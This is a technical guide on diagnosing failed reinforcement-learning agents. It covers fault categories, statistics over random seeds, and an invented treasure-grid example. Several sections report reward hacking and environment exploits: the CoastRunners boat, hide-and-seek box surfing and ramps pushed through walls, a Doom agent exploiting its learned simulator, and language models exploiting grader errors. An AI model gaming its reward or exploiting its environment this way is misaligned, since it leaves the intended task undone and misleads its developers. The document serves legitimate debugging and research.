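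In the seven cases that fit none of the categories, the environment ran as its designer specified, but the design was poor. The three with a fixed starting state are the closest in the data to goal misgeneralization. An agent that always starts in the same state can overfit to it. When it starts elsewhere, it may lose its competence or competently do the wrong thing, and the "fixed starting state" label doesn't distinguish between the two.

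Optimizer faults remain the most common despite the doubtful rows. There are 40 clear optimizer faults, while the reward row would have 35 instances even if it included every one that could plausibly be a reward fault. Thomas and colleagues also list 35 under "reward function".

However, the lead is larger on Stack Exchange, where optimizer faults make up 41 of the 66 instances (62%), than on GitHub, where they make up 19 of 46 (41%). Reward faults are more common on GitHub (24%) than on Stack Exchange (11%). All nine exploration faults come from Stack Exchange, while six of the seven cases of badly normalized observations come from GitHub. These differences are probably due to experience, since people who ask questions on a public site are more often beginners, and an established project that uses a good library gets a working exploration method with it. Beginners should therefore probably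 expect a different mix of faults than experienced teams.

### Sorting the reward-hacking anecdotes

The chapter on reward hacking in "AI Finds A Way" has six anecdotes under exploited rewards and six under exploited environments. These anecdotes divide differently under the criteria used in this report.

| Source | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Boat race; StarCraft shields; robot claw; Pokémon flowers | Colluding agents; hidden image data; evolved radio | 7 |
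| Environment | StarCraft takeover; Doom in a learned simulator | Hide-and-seek | 3 |
| Observation, optimizer or goal misgeneralization | None | None | 0 |
| Not a training failure | Humanoid that doesn't use its feet; GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | None | 2 |

The evolved radio is the only case that changes category. An evolutionary program meant to design an oscillator instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues treat this as an exploit of the environment. The scoring rule is the more likely source of the failure, because the radio waves were a normal part of the laboratory and the rule gave high scores to any output that looked steady for two milliseconds. This classification is still doubtful, partly because nobody had said whether the circuit was allowed to use outside signals.

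Two other cases in the reward row are doubtful. The hidden image data case involved an image-translation program that did not use reinforcement learning, though its training objective had the same kind of loophole. In the collusion case, one learning agent set the difficulty for two others and favoured one of them, and the researchers never fully established how it told them apart. The hide-and-seek case includes several exploits. Pushing a ramp through a wall relied on a physics bug, but running away across an endless plain broke no written rule.

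Two anecdotes are excluded because they don't meet the definition of a failure. The humanoid researchers removed the usual height limit to see what gaits would appear, and got one they had believed impossible. The GPT-4 anecdote comes from a safety evaluation in which staff suggested that the model hire a person to solve the puzzle. It may matter for other reasons, but no fault in training explains it.

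### Why the two kinds of record disagree

Incident lists overrepresent agents whose learning algorithm worked, because exploiting a loophole takes skill. The boat in the CoastRunners game, for example, circled a lagoon and timed its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared, which an agent with a broken optimizer would not have learned. The lists also overrepresent failures that make good stories, since few people would submit an account of training that failed because of a bad learning rate.

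Forum questions, by contrast, over-represent visible failures, because developers ask for help when they can see something is wrong, usually a score that won't rise. They have no reason to ask when the reward is rising, even if the agent is cheating, as the StarCraft agents did by running out of bounds.

The question must then have an accepted answer, and 84% of those that Nikanjam and colleagues found had none. They read 207 of these to see why. In 32%, someone had given a correct answer that the asker never marked as accepted, 27% were open-ended implementation problems, and 20% were about basic concepts. Requiring an accepted answer favours faults that a stranger can spot by reading a few lines of code, such as a missing exploration step. A loophole that shows up only in a video of the agent is much harder to diagnose from the code. Excluding cases with an unclear root cause adds to this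 bias by removing the hardest diagnoses.

Incident lists and bug studies both tend to miss goal misgeneralization. To notice it, a developer has to test the agent in situations where the learned goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour, and then recognize that the strange behaviour has a purpose. Even then, there may be no faulty line of code. Thomas and colleagues collected GitHub issues with labels such as "bug" or "error" and commits that contained the word "fix". A team that responded to goal misgeneralization by adding more varied training levels might not have used any of these terms.

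### Records for language models

No comparable count seems to exist for reinforcement learning on language models. The closest is *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), one practitioner's catalogue of 21 training failures and 37 traps, met or collected during projects that ran on one or a few GPUs. Each entry is a type of failure, so the catalogue doesn't show how often each type occurs. Four of the 21 failures, including a full disk and a memory leak, only stop or slow a run.

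Verma concludes that the optimizer "is rarely the problem" and blames the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. This conclusion differs from the muPRL counts mostly because Verma uses "optimizer" to mean the published algorithm, while this report also includes the learning code and its settings. Verma's catalogue classes padding tokens that leak into the loss as a framework problem, along with updated weights that never reach the copy of the model that writes the answers. It classes a clipping range that suits a different algorithm as a configuration problem. This report counts all three as optimizer faults. The two sources still disagree about the reward, which Verma considers the most under-suspected cause. That judgement comes from one person's projects, though it fits with the idea that forums undercount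 reward faults.

One of those projects also shows why faults are hard to count. Verma tried six times to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. In the first run, the model's answers lost nearly all their variety within about 30 steps. A forum post written at that point would have been counted as a single optimizer fault, but fixing the problem exposed a sparse and noisy training signal. The next changes revealed a bias related to answer length, then overfitting to a small set of tasks, then a learning rate that stayed too high for too long. The sixth run was stable but stopped improving, apparently because the tasks were too hard for the model.

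For graders, frequency may be the wrong thing to measure. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grader errors, finds that the outcome of training depends more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. A grader that misjudges 5% of answers at random mostly adds noise. But one that misjudges only one answer in a thousand could ruin the run if it always accepts the same trick, because once the model finds that trick, training will make it more and more common.

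### Using the counts as base rates

Optimizer faults make up 54% of the table of bug reports, but their share of all agent failures may differ. If an optimizer fault were four times as likely as a reward fault to end up as a solved question on a forum, the table's 60 optimizer faults and 18 reward faults would correspond to real frequencies in the ratio of 15 to 18, and reward faults would be more common. Nobody knows the true factor, because nobody records the failures that go unreported. OpenAI's check of ten reimplementations, which found subtle bugs in six, comes closer to a real rate because it started from programs rather than complaints. But ten is a small sample, and the check covered only implementation bugs.

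The counts are more useful when the symptom is known. If an agent built with a standard library has never earned a decent return, the optimizer's settings are a reasonable first thing to check. They are the most common source on both Stack Exchange and GitHub, even when the doubtful cases are counted as reward problems. Rewards and observations come next, with counts too close to rank. If an agent earns a high return while doing something unwanted, the anecdotes are the better guide, and they point to the reward and the environment. The seven-to-three ratio between those two is based on too few cases to determine which to check first. Neither kind of record gives a count for agents that did well in training but go wrong somewhere new.

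The best order for testing depends on how long each check takes as well as how common each fault is, so even reliable base rates would not be enough to determine it. Some checks take minutes, and others take days of retraining. Wrong termination flags account for only five of the 112 instances, but a developer can check for them by stepping through a single episode.

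## The first tests to run on a failed agent

Most of the early tests take minutes because they examine the existing agent without retraining it. Measuring how often the failure happens takes longer because it requires several new training runs, so it makes sense to start those first and do the other tests while they run.

1. Train the agent again with the same settings and several different seeds.
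2. Watch complete episodes from the failed agent and from the new ones.
3. Record four numbers: the return and the intended performance in the training environment, and the same two in the new situations where the agent has to work.
4. Run a random policy and a scripted policy in the same environments and record the same numbers for them.

### Seeds, videos and four numbers

A single run can fail or succeed by luck. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* gives an example from a very simple task, training a dot to move to the centre of a square. Settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. Someone who saw only one of the failed runs would probably have blamed the latest change to the code.

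The new runs need different seeds, because repeating the old seed can't show how common the failure is. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains agents in the robot simulator Gazebo, five runs with the same seed produced the same learning curve, while five runs with different seeds produced widely varying curves. Repeating the old seed is a good way to reproduce the failure for inspection, but even that may not work, because some calculations on graphics chips vary from run to run.

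If some seeds succeed and others fail, comparing their returns can help identify the cause, since all the runs share the same reward, environment and kind of observation. If the failed runs earned lower returns, the optimizer is the most likely source of failure, because the successful runs show that a higher return was achievable. Failed runs that earned higher returns probably exploited a loophole in the reward that the successful runs didn't find.

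A failure that doesn't recur in new runs may just be rare. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN did very badly in about 5% of runs on the test task PuddleWorld. At that rate, the chance that ten runs would all avoid the failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Videos of the agent can reveal useless behaviour that a healthy learning curve hides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Three of the four algorithms compared on this task averaged less, so a curve that levelled off at 130 would have looked quite good.

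It also helps to record how far the agent gets, because an agent that never completes the task may still have learned part of it. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several automated ways of designing rewards on DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach the exit. Agents trained with one method's rewards never reached the exit, but they picked up the key in 88% of episodes and opened the door in 85%.

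The measure of intended performance depends on the task. For a delivery robot, it might be the share of parcels delivered. The return is just as necessary, but people often leave it out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined eight papers that trained self-driving agents with extra rewards for intermediate behaviour, and only three reported the return. In the other five, a reader can't tell how much of the bad driving came from poor optimization and how much from the reward. If the reward has several terms, PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* advises tracking each one separately, since an agent may settle for whichever term is easiest to increase.

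When an agent does the task badly in new situations, its return there shows whether training it more in those situations would help. More training probably would help if the return is low, but not if it is high, because a high return for bad performance means the reward is wrong for those situations too.

### The learned policy against a scripted one

The most informative of these tests compares the learned policy's return with that of a scripted policy, which is written by hand to do the task as intended. Suppose the learned policy does the task worse than the script in training. If its return is still at least as high, the optimizer worked, and the fault is probably in the reward or the environment. If its return is lower, training missed a better policy, either because the agent lacks information or because the learning went wrong.

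If the learned policy does as well as the script in training and fails only in new situations, it has either learned the wrong goal or lost its competence in those situations. The table lists the usual patterns.

| What the tests show | Suspect first | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| In training, the learned policy does the task worse than the script but earns at least as much | Reward or environment | Log of raw events during the scripted run |
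| In training, the learned policy does the task worse and earns less | Observation or optimizer | Picture or printout of what the agent receives |
| The script does the task, but its return differs from the one the specification implies | Environment | Log of raw events |
| Some seeds fail, and the failed runs earned less than the others | Optimizer | Settings, then learning code |
| Some seeds fail, and the failed runs earned more than the others | Reward or environment | Videos of the failed runs |
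| The agent does well in training, then does something purposeful but wrong in new situations | Goal misgeneralization | More situations that separate the possible goals |
| The agent does well in training, then acts aimlessly in new situations | Capability failure | Comparison with the random policy |

The script only has to do the task and can read the true state, so it is usually much easier to write than a general solution. It should also be tested in the new situations. If it fails there as well, the cause may be an impossible task or a broken environment rather than the agent.

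A random policy provides a lower reference point. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista recommends checking whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward, because an agent that starts out acting at random can't learn from a reward it never receives. Bista also suggests running a policy that does nothing and one that is deliberately bad. If either earns more than the script, something is wrong with the reward or the environment, regardless of what the agent has learned.

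For a language model, a reference solution can replace the script. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), each test consists of an environment, an instruction, a program that checks for success and a reference solution, and the system validates the test before the agent attempts it. If the checker rejects a correct reference solution, there is no point in looking for the fault in the model.

When a task is too hard to script, such as making a humanoid robot walk, "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests editing a recorded episode instead. The edit removes the bad behaviour and changes as little else as possible. If the original has a higher return than the edited version, the reward probably has a loophole.

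*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, shows why behaviour alone is not enough to diagnose a failure. Its 5 × 5 grid has a goal eight steps from the start, with a reward of 10, and pits that end the episode with a reward of −10. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. When students change the pit reward to either +5 or +20, the agent heads into the pits, and the two cases look identical on screen.

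However, the best policy differs between the two cases. Walking to the goal is worth 6.38 from the start. The nearest pit is four steps away, so at +5 it is worth about 4.00, and the agent is giving up return because it has explored too little, which is an optimizer fault. At +20 the pit is worth about 16.9, so the agent is right to prefer it and the fault is in the reward. In a grid this small, one can compute the best policy exactly. In larger environments, the script can be used instead, but it is less reliable because a clumsy script may earn less than the best intended behaviour.

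Comparing averages can also hide a faulty reward. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained with a learned visual reward succeeded more often as training went on, but they also moved the wrong object more often. The reward model scored that failure far above the untrained policy's average attempt, because it looked like progress, so training made it more common. The model still scored successes above failures, so a script that always moved the right object should earn more than the learned policy. The table would then point to the observation or the optimizer, even though the reward was also at fault. Sorting episodes by outcome and comparing the average reward of each group would reveal the problem.

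### A treasure map with six faults

An invented example shows how the tests work together. An agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid. A small treasure worth 1 lies one step away, and a large treasure worth 10 lies four steps away. Both change position from episode to episode, so the agent has to look for them, but it can always reach the large one in four moves without picking up the small one. An episode ends when the agent picks up a treasure or has made four moves.

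The discount is 0.99, so a reward on the fourth move is multiplied by 0.99³. At the start, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.99³ = 9.70 and the small one is worth 1. The designer wants the agent to take the large treasure, and intended performance is the share of episodes in which it does. The failed agent takes the small one every time, so its intended performance is zero.

It isn't moving at random. In a working version of the game, a random policy takes the small treasure in about 33% of episodes and the large one in about 1.2%, for an average return of 0.44. Each of the following faults could explain the agent's behaviour:

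- **Clipped rewards.** A wrapper cuts every reward to at most 1, a common way to stabilize training. The large treasure is now worth 0.97, so the small one is slightly better.
- **A pickup that never registers.** The agent can walk onto the large treasure, but nothing happens.
- **A large treasure drawn as floor.** The agent could still guess where it is, but there are 15 possible squares and time to try only one of them. A guess is worth 9.70 ÷ 15 = 0.65, less than the small treasure.
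- **No exploration.** The agent always takes the action it rates highest. It soon bumps into the small treasure, rates that move above all others and never tries the longer walk.
- **Misleading training layouts.** In training, the large treasure was always the nearer one, one step away, with the small one four steps away. The agent learned to go to the nearest treasure.
- **A discount of 0.3.** The learning algorithm uses 0.3 instead of 0.99, so the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27.

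The training return distinguishes misleading layouts from the other five faults. With misleading layouts, the agent earned 10 per episode in training and always took the large treasure, failing only when the distances changed. With any of the other faults, it earned 1 per episode in training and took the small treasure from the start.

The next test is a scripted walk to the large treasure. It earns 0.97 if the rewards are clipped and nothing if the pickup never registers. Both returns are below the agent's return of 1, so either result points to the reward or the environment. A log of raw pickup events, recorded before any wrapper changes the rewards, contains a pickup worth 10 if the rewards are clipped and no pickup if the pickup is broken, even though the script reached the right square. Without the log, a return of zero could also mean that the game registered the pickup but the reward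 function gave no reward for it.

With the remaining three faults, the walk earns the full 9.70, so a much better policy exists than the agent's. A picture of the observation as it enters the network shows whether the large treasure is visible. If the treasure is missing, the observation is at fault. The picture must be taken there because the game's own display may be correct even when the agent's input is not.

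That leaves missing exploration and the low discount, both optimizer faults. The pickup log from training separates them. An agent that explores at random takes the large treasure about 117 times in 10,000 episodes, even if it later learns to prefer the small one, while an agent that never explores takes it rarely or never. PyTorch's checklist includes a related test of whether the agent's actions are close to random early in training.

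| Fault | Agent's return in training | Script's return in training | Raw pickup log for the script | Agent's observation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 1.00 | 0.97 | Pickup worth 10 | Correct | Reward |
| Pickup never registers | 1.00 | 0.00 | No pickup | Correct | Environment |
| Large treasure drawn as floor | 1.00 | 9.70 | Pickup worth 10 | Large treasure missing | Observation |
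| No exploration | 1.00 | 9.70 | Pickup worth 10 | Correct | Optimizer |
| Discount of 0.3 | 1.00 | 9.70 | Pickup worth 10 | Correct | Optimizer |
| Misleading training layouts | 10.00 | 10.00 | Pickup worth 10 | Correct | Goal misgeneralization |

All the returns in the table use the task's discount, 0.99. If the team had scored the low-discount agent at its own discount of 0.3, the agent would have earned 1 and the script 0.27, and the comparison would have pointed to the reward as the source of failure. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that a reward function and a discount factor together determine which behaviour ranks higher. In this game the ranking flips at a discount of about 0.46, where 10γ³ equals 1. A team should therefore choose the scoring discount before comparing any policies.

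Real environments are less tidy than the treasure game, which has one script, one kind of event and an observation that a person can read at a glance. The reader also knew the list of faults in advance. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark that injects faults, including clipped rewards and a discount of 0.3, into a similar grid to test who or what can repair them.

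### Confirming the source by repairing it

These tests identify a likely cause of the failure. The strongest way to confirm it is to correct only that component, retrain, and see whether performance on the intended task recovers. The return can't be used to measure this recovery, because correcting the reward changes the return's scale.

Jin and colleagues describe a useful practice for such experiments. Before each comparison, their system records what will change, what will stay fixed, the expected effect, and the number of seeds and training steps. In one of their examples, a policy touches an object but rarely moves it toward the target. The reward may encourage approaching the object but not holding it, in which case a new reward should make the policy hold on for longer. Or the observations may make it hard to learn where the target is, in which case better observations should produce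 more movement toward the target. Because these explanations predict different changes, the experiment can provide evidence against one of them.

On DoorKey, Jin and colleagues changed only the learning algorithm and its settings, keeping the observations, reward and exploration method fixed. Completion rose from 20% to 100% after 300,000 training steps. This is strong evidence that the optimizer was at fault, because an agent succeeded with the same reward and observations.

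Such a large change is hard to mistake for luck, but smaller ones are easy to misread. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents on the half-cheetah running task with identical settings but different random seeds, then divided them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). If the better group had been trained after a repair that did nothing, the repair would have seemed to work. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

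*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting an interval of plausible values instead of a single average or a label of "significant". For a repair, the interval should be for the difference in performance between the repaired and unrepaired agents. Checking whether each agent's separate interval overlaps the other's is not a substitute.

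Suppose a team trains an agent on a bigger version of the treasure game, and the agent takes the large treasure about half the time. The team finds that some large treasures are missing from the observation, fixes the drawing code, and retrains with the same five seeds. The invented results below are the percentages of episodes in which the agent took the large treasure.

| Seed | Before | After | Difference |
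|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 46 | 16 |
| 2 | 62 | 73 | 11 |
| 3 | 41 | 62 | 21 |
| 4 | 74 | 83 | 9 |
| 5 | 53 | 71 | 18 |
| Average | 52 | 67 | 15 |

A 95% confidence interval for the average difference is d ± t × s ÷ √n, where d is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences, n the number of seeds, and t a multiplier that is larger for smaller samples. Here d is 15, s is 4.95, n is 5 and t is 2.78, so the interval is 15 ± 6.1, or about 9 to 21 percentage points. The repair very probably helped, but the agent still misses the large treasure a third of the time, so the drawing code was not the only problem.

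The calculation pairs each run with the run that used the same seed. If the team had treated the two columns as unrelated groups, the interval would have been about −8 to 38, and the repair might have done nothing. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − (2/n) × Cov(before, after)

If seeds that do well before the repair also tend to do well after it, the covariance (Cov) is positive and pairing narrows the interval. In an economic simulation with 22 seeds, Sharma estimated that adding a basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on a standard scale. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing doesn't help if the repair changes training so much that runs sharing a seed are no longer alike. If the covariance is negative, pairing makes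 the estimate less precise.

The formula assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to confirm that. The bootstrap doesn't need this assumption. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed differences, with repetition, averages each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those averages. With very few runs, however, the resulting interval is too narrow. For the five differences above, it is roughly 11 to 19. In tests that pooled 26 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with about ten or more.

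Teams need more seeds to detect smaller effects. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured 95% intervals of about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Five seeds can therefore confirm a repair that doubles performance but will often miss one that improves it by 10%.

In the small treasure game, each trained agent either always takes the large treasure or always takes the small one, so an average is not very informative and it is better to count the seeds that succeed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still works when every run succeeds or every run fails. If all 50 seeds succeed, the interval for the true success rate is 92.9% to 100%. With only five seeds, it is 57% to 100% if all succeed and 0% to 43% if none do.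 Going from no successes to five out of five is therefore good evidence that the repair worked, though not that it will work every time.

### Two faults at once

When two components are faulty, fixing only one may change nothing, so a team that tests each fix separately by retraining might wrongly conclude that neither component is at fault. For example, a treasure agent that never explores and also sees the large treasure as floor would keep taking the small treasure if only one of these faults were fixed.

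The direct tests don't have this weakness. The large treasure is missing from the observation however the agent explores, and the training log has no large pickups regardless of what the observation shows. This is a good reason to finish all the direct tests before the first repair, even after one has found a fault.

A correct repair can also make the agent perform worse. Suppose the wrapper clips the rewards and the environment fails to register when the agent picks up the small treasure. The large treasure is then worth 0.97 and the small one nothing, so the agent correctly goes for the large one. Once someone fixes the pickup, the small treasure is worth 1 and the agent switches to it, which reveals the reward fault that the broken pickup had hidden.

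Fixing a bug can stop an agent from learning if another fault or a setting depended on that bug. This may have happened in the project that "Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper" describes, though the cause is unclear. The project's reward model compared pairs of video clips, and a bug randomly switched off different parts of the network for each clip in a pair. Fixing the bug stopped the agent from learning, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same as before. If the fixed component now works as intended, it is usually better to keep the fix and look for a second fault than to put the bug back.

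### When retraining costs too much

Repair experiments take a lot of computation. The same project needed about ten hours on 16 processor cores to train one agent to play Pong, or about 480 core-hours for three seeds. For a large language model, repeating the training even once may be infeasible.

A team can gather much of the evidence without training an agent. It can apply a corrected reward to stored episodes and see whether the intended behaviour now scores higher than the behaviour the agent learned. It can also run the script through a corrected environment, or inspect the values that pass between components. In the Pong project, training failed for a couple of months because of errors in how the code scaled rewards and pixels. These errors didn't show up in the reward model's accuracy, and the author was slow to look closely at the rewards it predicted. One clue was that training improved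 a great deal when the agent received the differences between frames, which removed the background, instead of the frames themselves.

Another option is to test the repair on a smaller task, such as one of the tiny probe environments that check the learning code. This can show that a component is broken, but not that the fault explains the full agent's failure.

Shorter runs also save money, but they can be misleading. Jin and colleagues followed three designs on DoorKey over 300,000 steps, and a team that stopped early would have kept the wrong one. One design reached the exit in 80% of episodes after 75,000 steps, then fell to 5%. Another started at 8% and reached 99.5% after 150,000 steps.

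A team can also test a repair by training a saved copy of the agent further instead of starting again. It should train an unrepaired copy for just as long, because extra training may help by itself. If the repaired copy does better, that supports the diagnosis. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against the diagnosis, since an agent that keeps repeating the same actions may no longer try the ones that would benefit from the repair.

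If the budget allows only one full run, it is probably best to correct every fault the direct tests found and then retrain. The team won't learn how much each correction contributed, and with a single seed it can't rule out luck. But this plan offers the best chance of a working agent, and the team can still see from the logs and pictures that each fault was real.

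## Checking the environment

When a scripted policy can't do the task, or does it but earns the wrong return, the first place to look for the fault is the environment, to find which part doesn't match its specification. Some environment faults stop learning altogether, while others leave the learning curve looking normal and cause problems only after training.

### Physics, resets and impossible states

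A physics simulator uses constants, such as masses and lengths, and an integrator, which advances the motion from one time step to the next. A mistake in either changes the task without necessarily making it harder to learn. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, give an example from Acrobot, where an agent swings up two hanging links using a motor at the joint between them. They added a reward based on the links' energy, which raised the average return during training from −147.8 to −91.3. When they computed the energy using twice the correct mass for the second link, the average was −90.8. The wrong mass was in the added reward and not in the training simulator, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a learning curve is a poor way to find a wrong constant. The error is more likely to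 show up when the policy moves to a real robot, where it may look like a capability failure.

Incomplete resets are easy to miss because the first episode works. Suppose the treasure game from the previous section puts the agent and the treasures back in place after each episode but never resets its move counter. Once the counter reaches the limit of four, every later episode ends after a single move. Only the small treasure is that close, so the agent learns to take it, just as it did with the six faults in the earlier example. A script that plays one episode in a fresh copy of the game still earns 9.70. If it plays 100 episodes in the same copy, it earns 9.70 once and nothing in the other 99, an average of about 0.10.

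The script should therefore run for many episodes in a row. A more direct test is to give a fresh copy of the environment and a heavily used one the same seed and actions, then check that their outputs match.

Simulators can also enter states that their designers never meant to allow, as when the StarCraft agents left the area in which they had control. Sometimes the simulation then visibly breaks down. In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, and some runs crashed because invalid numbers appeared in the simulation. The physics engine, MuJoCo, can save the 100 steps before such a crash, and these recordings showed the arm passing through itself. Frizza made self-intersection end the episode, which helped, but some runs still crashed. Further recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until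 the cube shot away at high speed, because an earlier change had made the contacts between objects too stiff.

### True endings and time limits

An episode can stop because the task is over or because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for environments, calls the first termination and the second truncation. No rewards remain after a termination, but after a truncation there would have been more if the episode had continued. In a racing game, an agent should plan for a fixed number of laps if it gets a termination signal after the last one, but should drive as if the race went on if it gets a truncation signal.

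The difference matters when the learning algorithm computes a target y for the value of a state. If r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, the correct targets for a task without a natural time limit are:

- y = r at a true ending
- y = r + γv(s′) at every other step, including a timeout

Bootstrapping means using the estimate v(s′) in place of future rewards. The common mistake is to use the target y = r at timeouts as well as at true terminal states, which treats future rewards as zero just because the episode reached its time limit.

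Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mistake on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Training episodes start in a random cell and stop after three steps. For cells that are not next to a goal, a third of the updates then happen at a timeout, and the faulty value settles at

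v(s) = ⅔ (−1 + 0.99 v(s′)) + ⅓ (−1),

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. Working outwards from the large goal gives these values:

| Steps to the large goal | Correct value | Value without bootstrapping at timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 12.0 |

In a cell four steps from the large goal and one step from the small one, the large goal is worth 44.6 and the small one 19, so the agent should take the longer walk. The faulty target makes the large goal appear to be worth only 12.0, so the agent goes to the small one. In the experiment, the agent with the faulty target always went to the closest goal, while the agent that bootstrapped at timeouts went to the more valuable one.

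A developer who saw this would probably suspect the reward. Doubling the large goal's reward to 100 would raise the 12.0 to 26.4, and the agent would start walking to the large goal. This would seem to confirm the suspicion, but every value in the table except those next to a goal would still be too low.

If the time limit is part of the task, y = r is correct at a timeout, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1 and every step in the trap gives −1, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can do no better than never jumping. If the designer meant the agent to know the time, this is an observation fault, and adding the remaining time to the input fixes it.

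Faulty handling of time limits can look like an optimizer problem. Pardo and colleagues found that on several simulated robots, PPO agents that could not observe the remaining time often kept pace at first with agents that could, then levelled off. As agents improve, they survive until the limit more often, so they meet more training targets that conflict because the agent cannot tell how much time is left. A plateau that begins when episodes start reaching the limit is therefore a clue that the time limit is being mishandled. In a grid task, performance fell quickly as the replay buffer grew, which a developer might well treat as a tuning problem. Once the agent bootstrapped at timeouts, the buffer's size hardly mattered.

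The effect also appears in standard benchmarks. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than other robots. It adds that researchers often overlook this setting or leave it undocumented.

If the environment sends the same signal for both kinds of ending, the fault is in the environment and should be fixed there. If it sends separate signals and the learning code merges them, the fault is in the optimizer. Even code that tries to bootstrap can use the wrong state. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast code for these calculations, points out that after a truncation the next value in the stored data belongs to the next episode. Bootstrapping from that value repeats the error in the three-square corridor, where the final square's value rose to 3.7.

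A developer can check by hand whether the code distinguishes timeouts from true endings by forcing one episode to time out and another to end properly, then printing the targets for their last steps. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and an estimated next value of 10, the target should be 10.9 for the timeout and 1 for the true ending.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents can find environment faults that their designers would not have thought to test for. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move during the hiders' head start.

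In early versions, the space had no outer boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders grabbed a movable wall during the head start and backed away behind it forever, so they always won. Packt Hub, a technology news site, described the endless running as rare, so the accounts differ on how serious the problem was. The researchers enclosed the space with walls and added a penalty, which Baker and colleagues give as −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

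Box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes. By then the hiders had learned to build shelters and lock the ramps at the edge of the play area, where seekers could not use them to climb in. The seekers then learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the movement command pushed an agent's body whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding it could move both. Baker and colleagues describe no patch for this, but the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building.

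Whether box surfing is an environment fault depends on what the designers specified. Baker and colleagues count it as one of six stages of strategy, but they also list it among the inaccuracies that agents exploited. If the designers specified that agents move by pushing against the ground, the simulator departed from the specification, but if they specified only that agents can apply a force to themselves, it worked correctly.

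The ramps are a clearer case, since solid objects should not pass through walls. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Baker and colleagues report no repair to the physics. In a simpler version of the game, they penalized agents for taking objects outside. Such a penalty can remove the incentive for the trick, but ramps can still pass through the wall. Seekers also found a contact bug that launched them into the air when they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

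Summary statistics are a weak way to catch such tricks. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, and box surfing increased box movement only slightly during the main part of the game. An alarm that fires whenever an object leaves the play area, or an agent travels through the air for more than a moment, would flag the first occurrence. But such alarms catch only the tricks someone has thought to write a rule for, so watching videos remains necessary. OpenAI said when it published the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

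### Doom inside a learned model

Some agents train inside a neural network that imitates the real environment and can take far fewer resources to run. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. The reward was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die.

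In some episodes, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever shooting. Sometimes its movements made a fireball vanish as it began to form. The agent could also read the network's internal state, which probably made the flaws easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to a game engine's memory.

A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness the network adds to its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. In that game, a random policy survived for 210 steps on average, and 750 counted as solving the task.

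| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
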